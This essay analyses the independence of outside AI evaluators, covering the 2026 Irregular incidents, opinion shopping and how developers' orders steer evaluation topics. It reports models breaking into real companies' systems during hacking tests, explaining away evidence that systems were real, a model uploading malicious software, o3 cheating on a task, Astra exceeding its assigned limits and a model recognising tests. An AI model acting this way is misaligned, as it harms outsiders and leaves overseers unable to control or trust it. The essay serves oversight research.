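Capability findings are especially weak evidence of an evaluator's independence, because they can also help to sell the model. The finding that o3 solves more hacking challenges than its predecessor could almost appear in an advert. Leicht describes a "rabbit-duck problem", in which people who are already worried see an alarming test result as proof of danger, while sceptics reply that the evaluator told the model to misbehave. Anthropic's complaint about Apollo's instructions was a mild version of that reply. A developer can therefore publish an alarming result and expect many readers to dismiss it.

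A lack of release advice doesn't prove much either. Writing around the time of o1, Leicht observed that evaluators rarely gave any because they knew they had little say in the decision. He wanted test results to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Someone other than the evaluators could combine their results and make the recommendation, so that no single vendor had to tell its client to cancel a launch.

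### Confidentiality, caution and fear

When an evaluator leaves something out, readers can't tell whether a contract forbade publishing it, the evidence was weak, or the evaluator was afraid of losing work.

If confidentiality is the reason for the omissions, the missing details should be those that would reveal secrets, whether or not they flatter the developer. The Hugging Face report seems to fit, since METR said OpenAI cut the number of reasoning excerpts to protect intellectual property. But a confidentiality agreement can be broad enough to cover conclusions too. In an interview quoted by the ControlAI adviser, METR's chief executive said that METR's early work was under confidentiality agreements, so it had no formal authorisation to alert anyone or say so if it found something concerning.

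Evaluators should be as cautious about reassuring results as about alarming ones. If an evaluator hedges only the alarming ones, caution probably isn't the reason. METR would not endorse either the low or the high estimate of Sol's abilities. It also found it hard to decide what counted as cheating. On one task, o3 often tried to read a set of answers that didn't exist, and METR counted this as cheating but acknowledged that others might not.

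Evaluators who fear losing access would be expected to omit or soften only their unfavourable findings. The ControlAI adviser reports that insiders said they couldn't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to their models. The insiders are anonymous, the account is second-hand, and the essay urges donors to fund ControlAI instead of evaluators. But one commenter who objected to much of the essay thought this was among its better criticisms, and METR makes a weaker version of the same point on the record in a footnote. None of this evidence is about fees. A paid evaluator would worry about losing income as well as access, and a vendor that had made its own mistakes, as Irregular did in 2026, would have another reason to keep quiet.

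The footnote also shows two motives that both lead to gentler wording, which makes them hard to separate. METR wanted to protect its own relationships, and it wanted other developers to keep inviting investigators, which would be good for the public.

Comparing an evaluator's private report with the published one would at least show which changes protected secrets and which only softened the message. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will be able to make this comparison for the evaluators working inside OpenAI.

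## The Irregular incidents of 2026: one vendor shared by four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' computer systems while Irregular was testing the models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but some test environments had a live connection. Irregular knew by the end of July that the problem involved all four developers. The public didn't learn of Google's involvement until 18 September.

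### From the first break-in to the last disclosure

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made the earliest known break-in in January. Other Claude models followed from April, and Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed at the time.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the attacks.

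Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 29 July, and Globes reported that Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular.

| Developer | Known dates of break-ins | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January; others from April | Its own search, 24 July | 30 July; the January incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
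| Meta | Not given | From Irregular, late July | By 6 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their incidents six days after learning of them. Meta said little at first, though CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The Indian Express reported that Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts.

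Google waited about seven weeks and disclosed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse.

Google said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities. It saw no need to tell the public, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company agrees to let outsiders attack its systems and pays them for finding weaknesses. But these three companies had not agreed to be attacked.

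Anthropic's first count was too low because its search had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluator it had asked to investigate. Anthropic disclosed the January incident on 9 September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Preparing for METR's investigation had therefore already improved the public record. METR's agreement gives it at least eight weeks and access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees.

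### What Irregular told the public

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that he had asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company couldn't give further details. The spokesperson added that there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't say whether "issues" meant faults in the tests or undisclosed incidents. Irregular had already told Google about the Gemini break-ins.

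A week later, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers". Google hadn't commented, so a reader could easily have concluded that only three developers were involved. Later in the post, Irregular wrote that the timing had let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. That was more accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that a fourth developer had not commented.

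*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after Google's confirmation, Irregular said all four developers' break-ins were part of the same issue. Constantin argued that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of their models would be a story about what the models can do.

### Where the accounts differ

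Irregular traced the incidents to one test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real website, and some models attacked the real site. OpenAI and Google also described a matching name. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved a matching name. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it.

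Irregular may be right that there was one underlying problem, since the same mistake in setting up internet access could have caused all of these incidents. But a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident, as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's post.

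Irregular wrote that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but did not give the number of either. The developers have now disclosed at least 12 such runs: seven at Anthropic, three at Google and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta. If Irregular's figure covers all of them, the company must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations. That is possible, since it runs thousands before each release, but no outsider can confirm it.

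The companies divide the blame differently. OpenAI attributed the internet access to a faulty test environment. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with its partner and wrote that both companies could have caught it by checking the connections or monitoring the tests. Irregular accepted part of the blame but pointed to how its customers had set up their software, according to Globes.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave another reason in November, blaming human error and time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If developers set those deadlines, their control over testing time may have contributed to the break-ins. But the connection went unnoticed from January until July, so one rushed test can't be the whole explanation, though a series of them might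 be if Irregular never had time to review its logs properly.

All the companies agree that the models didn't have to break through a barrier to reach the internet. They disagree more about how the models behaved once there. Irregular wrote that the matching-name incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, and Google said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". In July, Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it blamed the models' behaviour as well as poor security.

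In its September report, Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It was most worried about Mythos 5. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of that test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The break-ins therefore raised concerns about the models' behavior as well as supplier management.

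Anthropic criticised its own models more harshly than did Irregular, the vendor it had hired to test them. This may mean Irregular was going easy on its clients, especially since blaming the models would have drawn attention away from its own mistake. But Irregular's remark covered only the matching-name scenario, and Anthropic could run experiments and examine the models' internals. Irregular also didn't always play down the models' part. Lahav said in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

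### Why Irregular didn't mention Google

Irregular told its clients, and each client decided when to tell the public. If all of them had reasoned as Google did, the public might never have heard about any of the break-ins. The public couldn't rely on the organisations whose systems the models entered to report the break-ins either, because at least two hadn't noticed.

A confidentiality clause might have stopped Irregular from naming Google. OpenAI's older contracts required its written approval before evaluators could publish their research, and Google's could contain a similar requirement. The terms of Irregular's contracts aren't public. Irregular's founders mention in CTech's *We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026) that Dario Amodei signed their contract with Anthropic, but this shows only that a contract exists. Irregular wrote that it had waited "out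 of respect for" its customers' processes, which sounds more like courtesy than a legal duty. A clause protecting Google's name might still have let Irregular say that it had found incidents at a fourth developer, though with so few frontier developers, people might have guessed which one.

Irregular cited the continuing investigation, which is a good reason not to have published a final count in August, when Anthropic was still finding incidents. But it doesn't adequately explain why Irregular left out Google, since Irregular had known enough in July to alert the company.

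Irregular could also have worried about losing business. Google might have left if Irregular had exposed it, and other developers might have wondered whether Irregular would expose them too.

Irregular also had reason to keep quiet to protect itself. It had made a serious mistake, every additional client made the mistake look worse, and the companies whose systems the models had entered might sue. Irregular and the three developers known at the time didn't answer Martin's questions about possible legal action. Irregular would have had this reason even if it had hundreds of clients and none mattered much.

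The table lists evidence that could help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contract | A clause that covers security incidents and has no exception for harm to outsiders; a request to disclose that Google refused |
| Investigation | Records showing that Irregular was still unsure in August whether Gemini had broken into real systems |
| Commercial dependence | A contract that would have allowed disclosure; messages about keeping Google's business; more openness about clients that pay little |
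| Self-protection | Legal advice to say as little as possible; silence about details that clients had agreed to release |

None of this evidence is public, but Irregular's behaviour after September gives a small hint. Once Google had confirmed its incidents, Irregular no longer had to protect the identity of a fourth client. Bloomberg reported in November that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details. That is more consistent with Irregular protecting itself than with it keeping Google's secret, though a contract could also bar it from disclosing details of the tests.

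The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident in the same weeks and handled it more openly. It had deliberately given models internet access to download tools, and some of them took actions outside the test. The institute discovered this on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August and reported the incident publicly the next day. It named the models, described what they had done and promised an independent review. The institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, so such dependence doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet. It receives no fees from developers, but that may not be why it was more open, because it also has no investors to reassure and found that its incident had caused no harm.

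### What happened to Irregular's business

Irregular doesn't seem to have lost any clients over the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with it. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In an interview before Google's disclosure, Omer Nevo said that the company had lost no clients, its relationships with them had grown stronger and more people wanted to work there (Globes, *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026). By late September, investors were discussing a valuation more than three times the previous year's.

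Irregular's clients may think it does good work and regard the mistake as rare, fixable and partly their own fault. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The four developers may have had few alternatives to Irregular. Globes cited a CNBC report that named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the small number of organisations able to run advanced hacking tests on AI models. METR doesn't sell its evaluations, and Apollo is best known for studying deception. A developer that dropped Irregular might have had to do more of the testing itself. During the investigation, it would also have needed Irregular's help to find out what its models had done.

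Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This suggests that it wanted to keep using outside testers but wasn't satisfied with how they had been working. If each developer writes its own requirements, vendors will have to spend more on preparations they can't reuse for other clients.

The developers' next choices would help show whether they stayed with Irregular because they were satisfied or because they had no good alternative. If they lacked an alternative, they should move some work to another capable vendor once one appears. Satisfied clients would have less reason to. A higher price wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since clients may pay more for a vendor they like or for one they can't replace. Investors could also be betting on client satisfaction, on the lack of alternatives,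 or just on growing demand for hacking tests.

If Irregular was so hard to replace, it had less to fear from naming Google, so commercial dependence is a weaker explanation for its silence. But Irregular couldn't have known in early August that its clients would stay. It was a 45-person company that had just let its biggest clients' models break into other people's systems, so it had good reason to worry about losing those clients.

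The aftermath also raises doubts about how well reputation disciplines a vendor. DeAngelo's argument depends on clients leaving a discredited auditor. Irregular's clients learned that it had made a serious mistake, and apparently none of them left. They might react more strongly to dishonesty than to carelessness, but they would struggle to punish either if they couldn't find another vendor.

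## Whether developers change evaluators to get better findings

Irregular's clients stayed with it after a serious mistake, but a developer might be less forgiving of an evaluator that did its job well and found something embarrassing. Choosing or changing assessors to get a more favourable finding is called opinion shopping, and auditing researchers have found good evidence that companies do it. There is no clear case among frontier developers, but there have been too few chances to see one.

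### What counts as opinion shopping

Opinion shopping differs from ordinary switching in its motive. A developer may change evaluators because another one is cheaper, has better security or knows more about biology. It may also leave an evaluator that keeps raising false alarms, in which case the new findings would be both more favorable and more accurate.

Companies seem to do something similar with their auditors. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* looked at US companies that moved from one office of their audit firm to another between 2000 and 2015. The move improved their chances of avoiding a going-concern warning. But these companies tended to pick offices that rarely gave false warnings, and their reported earnings were of higher quality than those of companies that hadn't shopped for an opinion.

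Using several evaluators at once is usually a good sign, as long as the developer publishes all the results. Suppose a model has a serious problem that any one evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. If three evaluators test the model independently and the developer publishes all three reports, readers have a 97% chance of learning about the problem. If the developer publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the problem goes unreported is 66%, compared with 30% if it had hired one evaluator and published whatever that evaluator found. A developer could therefore get the benefits of opinion shopping without replacing an evaluator.

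At least one study suggests that replacing an adviser matters more than adding one. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examined large UK companies from 2002 to 2008 and found that executives got bigger salary rises in years when their company changed its main pay consultant, but not when it hired extra ones.

A developer can also move the work in-house. This is harder to classify, because the developer removes an outside opinion instead of buying a more favorable one.

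### Why a threat can work without a switch

An evaluator that expects to lose a client over bad news may soften the news, and then the client has no reason to leave. In the earlier example of an auditor with four clients and no liability, hiding a problem had an expected cost of 0.3 and saved a client worth 1, who would otherwise certainly have left. If the client would leave only with probability *w*, hiding the problem pays when

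w × 1 > 0.3

The evaluator reports the problem if *w* is 20%, and loses the client one time in five. If *w* is 50%, it hides the problem and keeps the client, so the stronger threat leads to fewer switches. An outsider who sees no switching therefore can't tell whether developers accept bad findings or evaluators have stopped reporting them.

The threat has to be believable, though. Evaluators often specialise, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a developer unhappy with Apollo's findings on deception couldn't easily ask a biosecurity group like SecureBio for a second opinion. It could more plausibly threaten to run the tests itself or to give Apollo a smaller role next time, which outsiders wouldn't see as a change of evaluator.

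More competition among evaluators could make the threat stronger. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. They did so mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients. Training and accrediting more AI evaluators would relieve a shortage, but it would also give developers more opinions to choose from.

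### How auditing researchers detect it

Chow and Rice (1982) examined whether companies change auditors to get better opinions, using a random sample of companies registered with the US stock market regulator. Companies that had received a qualified opinion, in which the auditor objects to some part of the accounts, changed auditors more often than others. But they didn't systematically move to firms that had given fewer qualified opinions. The study's more limited evidence on what happened afterwards suggested that changing auditors didn't bring more clean opinions either.

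This comparison can miss opinion shopping even when every company does it. Imagine two companies that each pick whichever auditor is less likely to give a bad opinion:

| Company | Chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor | Chance from a new auditor | Choice | Chance after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | Changes | 50% |
| B | 50% | 70% | Stays | 50% |

A researcher who compared the company that changed with the one that stayed would find no difference, even though each would have had a 70% chance of a bad opinion if it had made the opposite choice.

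In a study of UK companies published in 2000, Clive Lennox tried to estimate what would have happened under that opposite choice. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, explains the method and applies it to the US. He first used data on thousands of companies to estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has a new auditor. This gave him two predictions for each company:

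P₀ = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor

P₁ = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it hires a new one

He then tested whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when P₀ − P₁ was large, controlling for other reasons to change auditors, such as rapid growth or financial trouble. If they were, he counted that as evidence of opinion shopping.

The difference strongly predicted auditor changes in the UK. Lennox also showed that he would have missed the effect if he had left out the companies that kept their auditors, as earlier US studies had done. His US data covered 1996 to 1998 and included 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed its auditor. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These were less than 1% of all the cases, so a real effect is hard to detect without a lot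 of data.

Two other results suggest that he was measuring actual opinion shopping. The dismissals he attributed to it came later in the reporting period, perhaps because managers waited until they could guess what the auditor would conclude. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, were also less likely to approve these dismissals. When a committee objected, its independent members were more likely to leave.

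Later research gives much higher estimates because it counts companies that stay with a lenient auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study by Choi and colleagues of about 3,560 struggling US companies over nine years. They classed 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the other companies. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others.

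The 57% probably overstates how many companies were trying to influence their audit opinion. The researchers classed a company as a shopper if it made whichever choice, staying or switching, made a warning less likely. A company that never thought about its audit opinion would sometimes make that choice by chance. More worryingly, shoppers that changed auditors were more likely to have misstated their accounts, but shoppers that stayed were not. Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it hasn't yet recovered the cost of taking on the client, which is close to DeAngelo's original concern. The shoppers' new auditors also tended to be smaller firms with less reputation to lose.

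Companies might also shop among the people in an audit firm. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used Lennox's method on Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms but not between individual partners. An earlier Chinese study had found successful shopping between partners too. In AI, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends to work inside OpenAI, so a developer could in principle favour lenient individuals without changing the evaluator.

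### Which evaluators came back

The table shows which outside evaluators tested selected releases, and which critical reports came out between each release and the one listed before it. The list of evaluators is incomplete, so a missing name doesn't necessarily mean the developer dropped that evaluator. "UK" and "US" refer to the two government institutes.

| Release | Outside evaluators on record | Critical report since the previous listed release |
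|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| o1, 2024 | Apollo, METR, UK, US | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo, Irregular, METR, UK, US | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Irregular, METR | METR on o3's cheating |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, UK, US | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | UK institute on GPT-5.5's safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo, Gray Swan, UK | METR on Sol's cheating and on the Hugging Face attack |
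| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo (early version) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Andon Labs, Apollo, UK | Apollo's advice against deploying the early Opus 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | – |

Most of the 2026 entries come from the companies' own system cards: OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds Apollo and the UK institute to the entries for Astra, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the UK institute's results on Opus 5.

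Google isn't in the table because it often doesn't name its outside evaluators. If it replaced one after a bad report, readers of its system cards might not notice.

In all four cases where an evaluator criticised a developer and enough time has passed to see what the developer did next, the developer went back to the same evaluator. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic brought Apollo back for Opus 4.6. METR described o3's cheating in June 2025, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 that summer. After METR's report on Sol a year later, OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and then chose it as an embedded evaluator. The UK institute found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and later tested Astra.

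The critics don't seem to have become much gentler either. METR's report on Sol was at least as damaging as its report on o3. According to Futurum Group, the UK institute found that Astra sometimes exceeded its assigned task, including by carrying out simulated supply-chain attacks, even after testers had made the limits explicit. If these evaluators had feared that developers would switch to others, their second reports should have been milder. But neither takes fees from developers, and METR did change its tone after feedback from OpenAI on the Hugging Face report. Apollo is the only critic in the four episodes with a confirmed contract.

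Developers could also go back to a critic for a later model while making sure someone else makes the final assessment of the current one. This has happened twice. Anthropic relied on its own audits, not Apollo's, for the final version of Opus 4. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute couldn't properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix.

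Both cases look a little like opinion shopping, because the evaluator that found the problem didn't get to say whether the fix had worked. But there are also innocent explanations. Repeating a test takes time, and the developer had changed the model or its safeguards in response to the criticism, which is the purpose of outside testing. A developer could remove most of the suspicion by holding a release until the original evaluator had repeated its test.

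The clearest gap in the table is for GPT-5.5, whose system card has sections on five outside evaluators' work but none on METR's. This doesn't fit opinion shopping very well, because METR's previous report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was fairly reassuring, and METR returned for Sol two months later. METR could have been busy, or OpenAI could have decided it didn't need METR's tests for GPT-5.5.

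An evaluator can also decline the work. Apollo reportedly declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. Anthropic's system card still has a section on external testing by Apollo, so a credit in a system card doesn't mean that the evaluator reached a conclusion. If Apollo had then disappeared from later cards, outsiders could easily have blamed Anthropic for Apollo's decision. Lennox dealt with this problem by excluding auditors' resignations from his data.

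### Scale AI and Promptfoo

Developers sometimes change suppliers for reasons that have little to do with findings. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale after Meta invested heavily in the company in June 2025. They had an obvious reason to do so however Scale ranked their models, since a competitor now owned much of a supplier that knew about their training plans. Most of the business they withdrew was also probably for training data rather than evaluation.

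Scale both sells training data and ranks models, which shows how a developer could shop for better findings without finding a dishonest evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulated two companies with both roles, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in place of human staff. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' responses to 805 queries. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time.

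A developer could therefore improve its ranking by choosing the evaluator that had sold it training data, even if everyone acted in good faith. People might show a smaller or larger bias than the AI judges did. The tests also measured which answers a judge prefers, and an evaluator's taste should matter less in a test of whether a model can break into a network.

OpenAI's reported purchase of Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, can also be explained without opinion shopping, since a company may buy a testing firm for its technology and staff. The purchase still makes an outside tester part of a developer. Other developers that used Promptfoo would have the same reason to leave it as Scale's customers had, and OpenAI could no longer present Promptfoo's work as an independent opinion. Neither case is known to have followed an unfavourable finding, so it would be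 a mistake to count either as opinion shopping. Scale's case suggests that developers can leave a supplier quickly, at least where others sell something similar.

### What would allow a proper test

Four episodes in which the developer went back to its critic can't rule out opinion shopping. By the calculation used earlier for test runs, finding no dropped critics in four episodes is compatible with developers dropping up to 53% of them. If developers dropped half of their critics, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing this record. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent, although three of the four involve OpenAI. Only one episode involves an evaluator with a confirmed contract, so there is almost no evidence about that group.

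A single case of a developer dropping an evaluator that had criticised it wouldn't prove opinion shopping either. Outsiders would also need to know how often developers drop evaluators that haven't criticised them, and what a different evaluator would have found. Lennox could estimate both because he had more than 19,000 cases and audit opinions fall into a few standard categories.

There are far fewer AI evaluations to study than company audits. If developers dropped evaluators as often as US companies dismissed auditors, the roughly 166 outside evaluations in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* would include about seven changes. If opinion shopping explained the same share of changes as in auditing, it would account for about one of the seven. Developers could therefore shop for opinions as much as the companies Lennox studied, and there would still be hardly any cases to find.

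Better disclosure would help more than waiting for a larger sample. According to Lennox, listed US companies must promptly report a change of auditor, any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. They must also disclose whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change. The profession's own rules required the outgoing auditor to notify the regulator separately, so a company couldn't hide the change.

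Developers could do the same by listing every outside evaluation they start, including those that never appear in a system card. This would reveal the selective publication described earlier. When a relationship ends, both sides could state who ended it and why, and whether the evaluator had already shared a draft. The dates would matter because a developer that leaves a week after seeing a bad draft looks more suspicious than one that leaves between projects.

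Researchers would also need to know which evaluators are stricter. They could learn this from models that several evaluators test for the same risk. For example, Irregular and both government institutes tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. If evaluators also reported their conclusions on a common scale, researchers could begin to estimate what the others would have concluded about a model that only one had tested.

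Evaluators could publish lists of their evaluations without waiting for developers to disclose them. METR already lists those it has done in partnership with developers. If their contracts allowed it, Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan could do the same. Outsiders could then compare the lists with the system cards and ask about any evaluation that a developer had left out.

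## How developers' purchases steer what evaluators study

A developer can influence evaluators through the work it orders, even if it never drops one for criticizing it. If developers buy hacking tests for several years, their vendors will hire hackers and build hacking tests, and may know very little about how models affect lonely teenagers.

### How one order leads to the next

Suppose a vendor's team costs $400,000 for six months, and a developer offers $500,000 for a hacking test that would take that long. The team would also like to spend six months studying whether models manipulate vulnerable users, but no client has asked for that study. The hacking test would make the vendor a $100,000 profit and the manipulation study would lose it $400,000, so the vendor takes the hacking job.

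During the first hacking project, the team builds practice networks for models to attack and learns to tell a real break-in from a lucky guess. A second hacking project would now cost only $200,000, while the manipulation study would still cost $400,000.

A donor then offers the vendor $300,000 to study either subject. The vendor would make $100,000 by studying hacking and lose $100,000 by studying manipulation. The donor has no preference, but the vendor uses the money to study hacking because of what the developer bought earlier. To make the vendor equally willing to do either, the donor would have to pay $200,000 more for the manipulation study.

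The vendor could also pay for the study out of its profits. If the developer bought a second hacking test for $500,000, the vendor's profit from the two tests would be $400,000, which is what the study costs. But the developer might push down the price once the tests became cheaper to run, and the vendor's investors might prefer to spend the profit on growth.

Epoch AI's list of its paid work shows a similar sequence. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2026, OpenAI ordered an audit of the FrontierMath data, and Google DeepMind hired Epoch to evaluate an AI mathematics system on the benchmark OpenAI had funded. EPRI, which does research for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch on a different subject, the energy demand of AI training. The list doesn't show what Epoch would have studied without these clients, and Epoch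 might have built a mathematics benchmark anyway.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tests its models on 23 private hacking challenges that it developed with Irregular. Irregular calls itself a security lab, so developers' orders probably reinforced its focus on hacking more than they created it.

Developers also influence how evaluators work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and criticises earlier ones for treating models like chatbots. The advice may well be right, but a vendor that wants OpenAI as a client has a commercial reason to follow it whether or not it is.

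### Which subjects developers report on

When OpenAI described its outside evaluations in 2025, it gave biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as examples of the key risks they cover. It didn't mention bias, environmental impact or the working conditions of people who label training data.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how much detail developers and outsiders report on seven social-impact subjects. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

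The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject, so most of those papers covered it, but a developer scored zero for every subject its report skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was.

The differences between subjects are more informative. The table gives developers' average scores, calculated from the study's quarterly figures. These scores are lower overall than 0.77, probably because the 0.77 also includes results developers published after release.

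| Subject | All 186 reports | 2022 (17 reports) | First three quarters of 2025 (47 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
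| Data and content moderation work | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

A different mix of developers could explain some of the change since 2022, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within the same companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias had become "something we downplay" because of the political climate. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because it can embarrass a company's customers and is easier to measure. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are,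 but the motives fit the pattern in the scores.

The study provides less evidence about evaluators that work for developers. It left out evaluations by METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute because they cover other risks, such as biological weapons, so it can't show that fees drew vendors away from studying bias or privacy.

It does show that a subject can get plenty of attention without developers' orders, since academics and nonprofits do much of the work on bias. But outsiders had published hardly anything on the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. Developers know whom they hired and on what terms, but an outsider with a grant can't easily find out, so a lack of information may limit research on that subject more than a lack of money does.

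These gaps may also predate much of the market for paid evaluations. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, found none for several ethical and social risks, and few for models that work with anything other than text.

### Vendors that test models and help to improve them

A vendor that finds a problem can earn more by helping to fix it. Omer Nevo told Globes that Irregular helps developers train models as well as test them, and Gray Swan sells both attacks and defences. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform that customers can use to understand, debug and monitor a model and reshape its behaviour. Goodfire will use this platform at OpenAI, which described its own researchers as the main audience for the work.

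A vendor that evaluates a model it helped train is partly evaluating its own work. It may not want to report that its fix failed. Even an honest vendor could miss the failure, because it would probably have the same blind spots in both jobs.

Suppose there are 100 ways to get past a model's safeguards, and the vendor knows 80 of them. It helps the developer train the model to resist those 80, then tests the model with the same 80 and finds no weaknesses. The other 20 still work. A second evaluator that knew a random 80 of the 100 would find, on average, 16 of those 20. It would find fewer if it had hired similar people and read the same research as the first vendor.

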